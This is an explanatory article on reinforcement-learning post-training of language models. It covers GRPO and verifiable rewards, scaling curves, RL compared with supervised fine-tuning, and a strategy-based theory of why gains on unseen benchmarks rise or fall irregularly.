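# Out-of-distribution gains from reinforcement learning post-training: why improvements on unseen benchmarks appear irregularly during training

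## What reinforcement learning post-training changes, and what counts as an unseen benchmark

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a late stage in training a language model. A model that can already write fluent text generates answers to a set of problems, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the training algorithm makes similar answers more likely. During training, scores on problems like the training problems usually rise smoothly. Scores on other tests are less regular and do not move together. Some rise, some fall, and some stay flat for a long time.

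Two studies show the contrast between results in the subject used for training and results outside it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a long run on maths problems and used it to predict the second half, out to 100,000 GPU-hours. The measured scores followed the prediction closely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models got better at maths, but on many tests outside maths, one improved and the other got worse.

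Those two models have 14 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all the controlled evidence on the question comes from open models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to the leading companies' strongest models.

### From pre-training to verifiable rewards

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the whole training sequence because the institute published the data and checkpoints for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) first pre-trained the models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. After that they used preference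 tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL.

The RL stage mostly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert, Morrison and colleagues introduced in *Tülu 3* (2024). In RLVR, a program checks whether the answer is right. For maths, the Olmo checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs the model's program against test cases. For instructions such as a required length or format, small functions test each constraint, and the answer earns a 1 only if it meets all of them. Open-ended chat has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues had another language model grade those answers.

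In discussions of RL, the "base model" is the model before the RL run, even if it has already had other post-training. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, went through both SFT and preference tuning before RL, whereas Cheng and colleagues started RL from the pre-trained Qwen model. This matters when comparing results, because two "gains from RL" may be measured from very different starting points.

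### One update, step by step

Most of the runs discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with a trained reward model as the scorer. RLVR replaces that model with a checking program.

Suppose that the training question is a maths problem and that the model writes eight answers to it. The checker finds two of them correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO then gives each answer an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than its siblings:

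advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero because the two large positive ones balance the six smaller negative ones.

Every token in an answer gets the advantage of the whole answer, so a useless detour in a correct solution gets the same +1.73 as the decisive step. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. For each token, it takes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a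 correct answer by more than 20% doesn't increase this objective further, nor does lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 20%. This keeps a single batch of answers from changing the model much. The updated model then answers a new batch of questions, and the process repeats. Cheng and colleagues used 512 questions per step with 16 answers each, for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million answers in total.

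If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages above would become +0.75 and −0.25. They leave out the division because it inflates the weight of questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. With the division, if one answer in eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. This choice may not matter much, since Khatri and colleagues found similar performance with three ways of normalising the advantage.

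This objective depends only on the training task. The questions come from the training set, the rewards come from the checker, and the mean and spread come from the eight answers to one question. The original GRPO also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model (the "KL penalty", after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift), but it compares the two models only on answers to training questions. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that many recipes now omit this penalty. In a run on maths problems, the objective has no term for legal questions or pleasant conversation. But all tasks share the same weights, so an update that makes certain maths solutions more likely also changes the model's answers to everything else. These changes can improve or worsen performance on other tasks, and the objective doesn't measure either effect.

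### Kinds of distance from the training problems

A test is in-distribution when its problems are of the same kind as the training problems, even if the individual items are new. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its problems differ from the training problems in difficulty, rules, format, subject or the kind of behaviour they test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the OOD label alone does not show what has changed. It helps to order tests by how far they differ from the training problems.

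The unseen tests closest to the training data use new problems of the same kind. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 randomly chosen problems from their training collection of about 53,000 and tested the model on those. Their smooth curve shows scores on this set.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function that transforms strings of digits and an output, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. After RL on 18 functions, the model scored about 90% on six functions not seen in training. On harder problems, which asked for three to six inputs instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%.

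A test can also change the rules or format of the training task. Lambert gives two examples from experiments by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues. In a card game, the player must combine four cards with arithmetic to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the directions are absolute (north, east) in training and relative (left, right) in the test. Pang and Wang's most severe test roughly fits this category too. A function's input and output always had the same length in training, but they did not in this test. Accuracy fell to 6%, though the prompt had the same form.

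Benchmarks in a new subject differ more in content from the training data. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their base models on 16 benchmarks in maths, code, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19% in the others. Results varied widely between models. One 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths gained 5.1% in maths and 1.7% in other subjects, while a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.12% in coding and lost 23.31% in other subjects.

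A benchmark differs most from the training tasks when it tests a new kind of behaviour, with a different standard for a good answer. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only on tasks like those in IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact constraints. As the model's IFEval scores rose, its scores fell on AlpacaEval, which rates the quality of chat responses. Adding other kinds of training data, including chat graded by a language model, prevented the drop.

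The ladder orders tests by what has changed, which is a poor guide to how much the score will drop. Pang and Wang's model lost more than 80 points on a test that used the same puzzle, while some of Hu and colleagues' models were tested on new subjects with no drop in score.

Researchers use "held-out" and "unseen" to mean quite different things. Khatri and colleagues take their held-out problems from the training collection itself. Pang and Wang's held-out functions are new, yet they count the test as in-distribution. *DeepSeekMath* reports RL on questions related to two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and classes all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain, though these are also maths tests. In *Tülu 3*, "unseen" describes benchmarks whose scores Lambert and colleagues did not look at while choosing data and settings. That guards against tuning the recipe to the test, but the test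 may still resemble the training data.

In Olmo 3, for example, Ettinger and colleagues list IFBench, another test of exact constraints, as unseen, and the 7-billion-parameter Think model's score on it rose from 28.3 to 41.6 during RL. But the RL data included constraints from IFBench-Train, a companion set made for training. Strictly, an unseen benchmark is one whose family of tasks played no part in the training or in the choice of training settings. IFBench does not meet that standard here, so the gain provides little evidence of transfer, meaning improvement on OOD tasks caused by training on other tasks.

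Some of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from this loose vocabulary. Khatri and colleagues found predictable gains mainly on new items of the same kind as the training data, and used a maths competition, AIME 2024, as a check slightly further from that data. Hu and colleagues found poor transfer to new subjects. These findings are compatible, and Cheng and colleagues make a similar point, noting that earlier scaling studies tested their predictions only on data from the training distribution. Clearer terms would not remove all of the disagreement, because Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions even with the same training data and tests.

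### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of benchmark problems that a model solves in a single attempt, usually averaged over several samples. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability R of solving a given problem on each attempt, its probability of solving that problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − R)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all the problems.

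Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve one of a test's two problems half the time and the other 2% of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 26%. With 100 attempts, it is practically certain to solve the easier problem and has a 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% chance of solving the harder one, so its pass@100 is about 93%. If RL raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and reduces it to zero on the harder one, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@100 falls to 50%, so whether the model has improved depends on how many attempts the user allows.

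Cheng and colleagues most often found that RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, RL on maths raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. If the base model had had a 3.8% chance of solving every BoxNet problem on each attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them within 1,024 attempts. Its pass@1024 was only 34%, so its successes came from a minority of the problems, and its chance on most of the others was well below one in a thousand.

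### What a run records

During a run, engineers watch several curves that measure different things and update at different rates. The training reward is the average score of the model's answers in the current batch. It is available at every step without extra work, because the algorithm needs those scores anyway. Logs usually also show the length of the answers and the drift from the starting model. Lambert describes the public log of one run on an older Olmo model, in which the reward climbs while the drift first rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he considers healthy.

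Khatri and colleagues' runs passed over the same problems many times, so a rising training reward could partly reflect familiarity with those problems. They therefore also computed a validation score on 1,000 problems kept out of training, sampling 16 answers to each problem every 100 steps.

Measuring a benchmark score requires a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in the run. Training-time evaluation means testing checkpoints during training in order to steer, stop or judge the run. It takes a lot of compute for models that reason at length. The Olmo reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during RL, and Ettinger and colleagues report that checkpoint evaluation used a larger share of compute in post-training than in earlier stages. Benchmark curves therefore tend to have far fewer points than reward curves, even in long runs such as the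 one Ettinger's team later extended by 21 days to make Olmo 3.1.

These evaluations also influence how models are trained. To choose the mixture of training data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on single datasets and followed benchmark trends over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. A benchmark used this way is no longer strictly unseen, even if none of its items enter the training data. Looking at the reward alone would have taken less compute but been misleading, because training on one domain gave a higher reward in that domain than training on the full mixture, yet the mixture did as well or better on the benchmarks.

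## The view that gains on unseen tasks grow predictably with training

On an optimistic view, RL post-training teaches generally useful skills, so scores on unseen tasks should rise as training goes on, and the early part of a run should be enough to forecast the rest. Two bodies of work support this view. Comparisons between RL and SFT show that RL tends to raise scores on unseen tasks where SFT lowers them, and scaling studies show that scores under RL follow smooth curves. However, the comparisons don't fit curves to the scores on unseen tasks, and the scaling studies fit theirs mostly to scores on familiar tasks.

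### Changed rules and changed pictures

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks: a card game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24, and following street directions. They started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that takes text and images, and used SFT to teach it the answer format. They then trained one copy with RL and another with more SFT, using the same amount of compute for each. During RL, a program checked each answer and gave feedback, and the model could revise its answer over several rounds.

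The tests then changed either the rules (new values for the face cards, relative instead of absolute directions) or the pictures. In the picture tests, models trained on black suits saw red ones, and models trained on routes in New York had to navigate other cities.

| Test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, new card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
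| Navigation, relative directions, text (steps correct) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, relative directions, images (steps correct) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL raised all six scores and SFT lowered all six. SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is roughly what we would expect if the model kept answering "north" after the instructions changed to ask for "left".

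The RL gains vary a lot. RL added only 3 or 3.5 points on new card values, but 61 on the test in other cities. The 61-point gain may be based on very few routes, since the three scores in its row match 3, 14 and 2 successes out of 18. The gain also depended on how many chances the model had to revise its answer. With the same training compute, RL added 0.48 points on the text card game with new values when there was one round of checking, and 5.99 when there were ten.

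The starting checkpoint mattered too. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's rambling outputs earned no reward from the checker. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL could not restore the out-of-distribution score.

### From maths to other subjects

A card game with new card values is still the same game. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at larger changes. They tested more than 20 open models that other groups had trained to reason, using four benchmarks in each of three groups: maths; other reasoning, which covers science, coding, planning and medicine; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. To compare models, they defined a transferability index:

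index = 100 × (average relative gain on the group) / (average relative gain in maths)

A positive index means that scores on that group of tasks rose along with maths scores. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the detailed results have a negative index, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. The exception is DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8. The methods differ less on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models also improved.

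These models differ in base model and training data as well as method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems, once with RL and once with SFT. For RL, they used GRPO, rewarded only correct final answers and applied no penalty for drifting from the base model. For SFT, they had the larger Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the smaller model to imitate them.

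RL and SFT did almost equally well in maths, raising the base model's average from 27.7% to 53.8% and 49.8% respectively. On other reasoning tasks, RL raised the average from 30.2% to 51.0% and SFT raised it to 45.3%. (The paper reports 60.0% for RL, but the RL model's four scores average 51.0%.) The methods differed most on tasks that need little reasoning, where RL raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2% and SFT cut it to 21.1%. The RL model beat its base on all eight benchmarks outside maths, which is probably the best single result in favour of this view.

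The size of the transfer is harder to say. The RL model's index on the low-reasoning tasks is 29, because its relative gains on the four tests (182%, 14%, 9% and 1%) averaged about 52%, against 176% in maths. The 182% comes from CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA the index would be about 5. The score also rose sharply from a low base on ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test, from 10.7% to 65.4%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the base model was probably failing to answer in a usable form, and part of the gain may come from fixing that.

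The experiment also covers only one base model. Another model might behave differently, since Cheng and colleagues found opposite results for Qwen and Gemma.

### Why RL disturbs a model less than SFT

The usual explanation is that RL is "on-policy": the model trains on answers it has written. SFT is normally "off-policy", because the answers come from people or another model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training finds a solution close to the original model, which protects the model's other abilities.

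They measure closeness with the KL divergence. For one question it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows when the trained model makes answers unlikely that the base model favoured. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over questions from the new task, so nobody needs to know in advance which old abilities are at risk.

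An invented example shows why the source of the answers matters. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 50% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the remaining 40%. RL rewards A and B equally. In the ideal case, it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the right ones, which gives 83% A and 17% B. An SFT teacher who always uses B trains the model to use B 100% of the time. Both models now always solve this problem, but the SFT model has moved much further from the base model. The divergence from the new model to the old one is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 for RL and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for SFT.

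Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. With right-or-wrong rewards and some idealising assumptions, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO converges on the perfect solution nearest to the starting model. The proof uses the divergence from the new model to the old one, as in the example, while their best predictor of forgetting uses the divergence from old to new. This difference is probably minor, because the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in their small-scale tests.

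In the main experiment, researchers used RL or SFT to train dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, with many different settings, and then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As the RL models improved on the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The SFT models improved by similar amounts, but their benchmark scores clearly fell, most of all when the new task was maths.

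To test the cause, they used a network small enough to train many times. They trained it to sort images of digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. They then built a set of SFT labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the divergence rather than on whether the training method is RL. In the language models, the divergence accounted for less of the variation, at 71%.

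Another experiment separated two features of GRPO, which trains on the model's own answers and also makes the wrong ones less likely. On the chemistry questions, a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model did about as badly as SFT. In the ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan's team likewise concluded that on-policy training is what helps transfer, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

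Their controlled models fit this account fairly well. On instruction-following prompts, the RL model's divergence from the base model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for an SFT model trained on shorter solutions. When asked to write a resignation email, the RL model chose 14 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, while the SFT model chose 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" from its maths training. The methods differ less clearly in how much they changed the models' internal activations. On the low-reasoning tasks, the average shift was 36.9 for the RL model and 38.2 for the SFT model whose scores fell by more than half.

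Closeness to the base model can explain why RL does little damage, but not why scores on unseen tasks rise, since a model that never changed would have zero divergence and no gains. This explanation also makes RL's advantage over SFT depend on the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can sometimes match or beat RL, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the remaining gap in generalisation.

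### The ScaleRL curve

For the claim that gains are predictable, the main evidence is Khatri and colleagues' work on ScaleRL, their name for a training recipe that stays stable in long runs. Their curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the share of validation answers that are correct. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point.

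For the longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. They left out the earliest scores because these rise quickly and don't follow the same pattern. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. At 50,000 hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model should have made 1 / 1.075 = 93% of its eventual gain. At 100,000 hours, the same term is 0.023 and the share of the gain is 97.7%. If the starting score were 0.30, the curve would give a score of 0.621 at 50,000 hours and predict 0.637 at 100,000.

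The measured scores matched the forecast, but the test is easier than its scale suggests, because predicting no change after 50,000 hours would also have been nearly right. The second half of the run contributes less than 5% of the total gain, which is at most about 3 percentage points, whatever the starting score. By comparison, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points across three repeats of a smaller run.

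The curve did correctly predict the level at which the score would flatten. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the standard form for pre-training, to the same points, it put the ceiling at 100%.

Knowing the ceiling helps in choosing between recipes, because early scores can mislead. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model needed more than four times as much compute to make half its gain, but the ceiling rose from 61.0% to 64.5%. Computing the network's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. In a talk at the 2026 ICLR conference, they stressed that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

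A second study found similar regularity over a wider range of model sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. They tracked the error rate L on 500 held-out problems and fitted

log L = −k × log C + E.

Each doubling of compute therefore cuts the error rate by the same proportion. If k were 0.1, each doubling would remove about 7% of the remaining errors. The value of k rises with model size but levels off, and E sets the starting level. A fit to the models up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The same equation also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

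Tan and colleagues' equation has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to conflict with ScaleRL. The likely reason is that most runs stop before they reach a plateau. Cheng and colleagues point out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most research budgets, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute approximates the results well until then.

### How unseen the held-out problems are

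The main objection to this evidence is that the curves don't measure performance on unseen kinds of task. Khatri and colleagues took their validation problems from the training collection, so the fit shows that the model gets better at new problems of a kind it is practising. They did this deliberately, following the custom in pre-training research, and they suggest that scores on outside benchmarks may be the wrong measure for studying predictable scaling. They also say that a full account of generalisation is beyond the scope of their paper.

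They do offer some evidence from outside the collection. Scores on AIME 2024 rose steadily with compute in the main run, and across experiments the recipes that did better in validation tended to do better on outside benchmarks too. When they trained on maths and code together, performance in each subject followed its own smooth curve, though code was no longer an unseen task.

Their experiments with batch size, the number of answers that go into each update, are evidence against this view. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising. So even in the study that best supports the view, a good fit on held-out training problems did not guarantee progress on outside benchmarks.

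Tan and colleagues' results show the limit more directly, because they tested the same models in several subjects. Scores on four other maths benchmarks, from school problems to AIME, improved steadily with compute. Scores on a coding test and a broad science test barely changed, and on logic puzzles the larger models got worse.

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new large commercial model on 8 April, Meta states that the gains from RL "predictably generalize", and supports this with two plots against the number of RL steps. The first shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, both rising in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Because pass@16 rises too, Meta concludes that the model is becoming more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. The second shows accuracy rising smoothly on held-out tasks that, according to Meta,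 the model did not see in training.

This is the closest anyone has come to saying outright that gains on unseen tasks grow predictably for a model of this kind. It matters because the controlled studies use much smaller models. But Meta doesn't say what the held-out set contains. If it consists of new maths and coding problems, the plot repeats the ScaleRL result on a larger model, but if it covers subjects and kinds of behaviour that played no part in training, the plot is much stronger evidence than anything in the open literature.

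A single accuracy curve could also hide declines on individual benchmarks and changes in how the model solves problems. If eight of ten equally weighted benchmarks rose by 5 points and two fell by 5, the average would rise by 3. The same announcement describes an abrupt change of behaviour on AIME and some other tests. The model first improved by thinking longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens because training penalised long reasoning, and later lengthened its answers again.

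The view that gains are predictable is therefore well supported for new problems of the kind used in training. There is also good reason to expect on-policy RL to harm other abilities less than ordinary SFT does, at least in open models of up to about 32 billion parameters. Neither finding is enough to forecast gains on a particular benchmark in another subject, which would require fitting curves to that benchmark. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, their forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average over all tests, but less so for coding and planning.

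## The view that gains carry over only where the same reasoning strategies work

Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same problems but did not improve on the same benchmarks, so gains on unseen tasks must depend on more than the amount of training. One explanation is that RL mainly changes which methods a model uses. Training on maths makes some reasoning strategies more common and others rarer, including on tasks outside maths. A benchmark score then rises if the favoured strategies work there, and falls if the benchmark requires strategies that training has made rare. On this view, someone who knew which strategies each benchmark requires could predict the seemingly irregular scores.

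### Opposite results from the same training

Cheng and colleagues tested the two maths-trained models on 14 benchmarks outside maths. On eight of these, one model improved and the other got worse. Both models improved on two benchmarks and both got worse on four. The table shows some of these results, with one maths test for comparison.

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
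| MATH500 | Maths | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ToolUse | Calls to software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

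The two runs differ in more than the model family. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, while Qwen had only been pre-trained. Gemma also learned much less from the maths problems, gaining 2 points on MATH500 against Qwen's 12. In two of the eight reversals, one model's score changed by less than one point. Even so, the gaps on ACPBench and MC-TACO are large.

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers before and after RL to find out whether the models' methods had changed. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and sampled 16 answers per question from each version. A language model described the method in each answer, then grouped the descriptions, which were not labeled by version. Two methods counted as different only if they represented the problem differently or relied on a different main idea.

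The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For example, one coding question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 answers, eight searched a sorted list, six compared pairs with nested loops and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 searched a sorted list.

Of the 3,840 answers after RL, 12.7% used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. RL may not have invented these strategies, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples (0.95^16). The 12.7% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of answers with a new strategy.

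A more serious gap is that these counts cover only Qwen, and only benchmarks on which its score rose (three maths tests, two coding tests and GPQA-Diamond). They show that RL narrows the choice of strategy where scores improve, but they provide no evidence about the benchmarks where scores fell, such as ToolUse and IFEval, where evidence for the view is most needed.

### The transfer equation

Cheng and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical model in which answering a question x has two stages. The language model first picks a strategy z and then carries it out to get an answer y:

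π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z).

A model's score on a question is the chance that it picks a given strategy times the chance that it then carries out that strategy correctly, summed over all the strategies that can solve the question. The score can therefore fall even if the model carries out every strategy as well as before, because it now picks the wrong one more often.

What happens on a new question x′ depends on how similar it is to a training question x inside the model. The theory represents each question by a fixed list of numbers, φ(x), called its features, and defines the overlap as

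c = ⟨φ(x′), φ(x)⟩ / ‖φ(x)‖²,

where the top is the inner product of the two lists and the bottom is the squared length of the training question's list. The overlap is 1 if the two questions have the same features and 0 if they have nothing in common. It can also be negative. With one training question, the transfer equation is

new probability of z on x′ ∝ old probability of z on x′ × (probability of z on x after training / probability of z on x before training)^c.

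The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. With many training questions, the right-hand side has one such ratio for each question, raised to the power of that question's overlap.

Suppose there are two strategies, A and B. On the training questions, RL raises A from 0.4 to 0.9, so B falls from 0.6 to 0.1. On a new task, A starts at 0.3 and B at 0.7, and the overlap is 0.5. Then

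- A: 0.3 × (0.9 / 0.4)^0.5 = 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45
- B: 0.7 × (0.1 / 0.6)^0.5 = 0.7 × 0.408 = 0.286

Dividing each by their sum, 0.736, gives 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B. If only A can solve the new task, and the model always carries it out correctly, the score rises from 30% to 61%. If only B can solve it, the score falls from 70% to 39%. The training, the overlap and the starting probabilities are the same in both cases. The overlap determines how far the preference for A spreads, but whether that raises the score depends on which strategy solves the new task.

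Under this theory, the same training can help one model and hurt another, as with Qwen and Gemma, because two models can represent the same questions differently, which changes c, and can start with different preferences.

The equation also implies that performance on a task with low overlap changes late, after the training score has made nearly all its gains. If c were 0.1 in the example, A's share on the new task would be only 0.36 when its share in training reached 0.9, and only 0.47 when its share in training reached 0.999.

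With enough training and a near-zero penalty on drift, the model drops every strategy except those with the most support from training, weighted by overlap. It uses the remaining strategies in the same proportions as the base model. Suppose that on a new task the base model uses strategy A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, and that training supports A and C equally. The trained model then uses A 60% of the time, C 40% and B never. Its score doubles if only C can solve the task and falls to zero if only B can.

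Under the same theory, SFT strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, so whether it does more damage than RL depends on how well those strategies suit the student. Cheng and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 benchmarks outside maths, while Qwen's fell on ten and rose on four. Qwen scored 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47.3% after RL. Qwen may have done better than Gemma because the teacher came from its own model family, but the experiment had no Gemma teacher to test this.

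### How far the theory fits real models

The proof assumes that the features stay fixed during training, that all questions draw on one shared list of strategies, and that the training questions are orthogonal, meaning they have zero overlap with one another. Orthogonality is only for convenience. The result also holds if the questions are linearly independent, but that still requires features with at least as many dimensions as there are training questions. To turn the change in strategies into a change in score, the theory also assumes that training doesn't affect how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. Real RL changes the whole network, so both the features and the model's skill at carrying out a strategy can change.

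Cheng and colleagues support the theory with individual cases, but do not estimate c for Qwen or Gemma. The best case is a CodeContests problem that asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes about five billion operations, but sorting the list first makes the sum quick to compute. The base model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and the correct program they describe sorts the list. After RL on maths plus 5,000 coding problems, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs ran out of time. The theory predicts this if training made the sorting strategy rare. The same run raised single-attempt accuracy on the whole benchmark from 19.7% to 31.6%.

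The cases of forgetting outside maths and coding fit this view less well. On a ToolUse question about axolotls, Qwen made the correct call both before and after RL. After RL, however, it then asked for the tool's output, imagined the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked the answer wrong. On HaluEval, which asks whether a given answer contains false information, the trained model accepted a claim that one magazine was older than another, although the background text suggested the opposite. Failing to stop and misjudging a fact could both be called changes of strategy, but if any change in behaviour counts as one, the theory is compatible with every possible result and so can't predict which will occur.

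### A strategy that failed to carry over

Pang and Wang avoid this problem because their digit-string puzzles have only two main strategies. The model can work backwards through the code from the output, which they call derivation, or guess complete inputs and check them, which they call enumeration.

The choice matters a lot in one of their test puzzles. The function adds the first and last digits of the input and takes the remainder after dividing by 5, which gives the first digit of the output. It then replaces each middle digit with its remainder after dividing by 5 and drops the last digit. The output is 424331344, and the model must find three inputs. Working backwards is easy, because the model can copy the middle digits from the output and choose first and last digits that add up to 4 or 9, as in 4243313440, 4243313445 and 9243313440. Guessing is very unlikely to work, because only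 5,120 of the ten billion possible inputs are correct, about one in two million.

Accuracy fell from about 90% on familiar puzzles to 6% on puzzles like this one, which change the length of the string. The share of answers that used derivation also fell, from 85% to 48%. In most failures, the model listed combinations of digits until it ran out of tokens. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model from Google, labelled the strategies, and its labels matched Pang and Wang's own on 96 of 100 answers.

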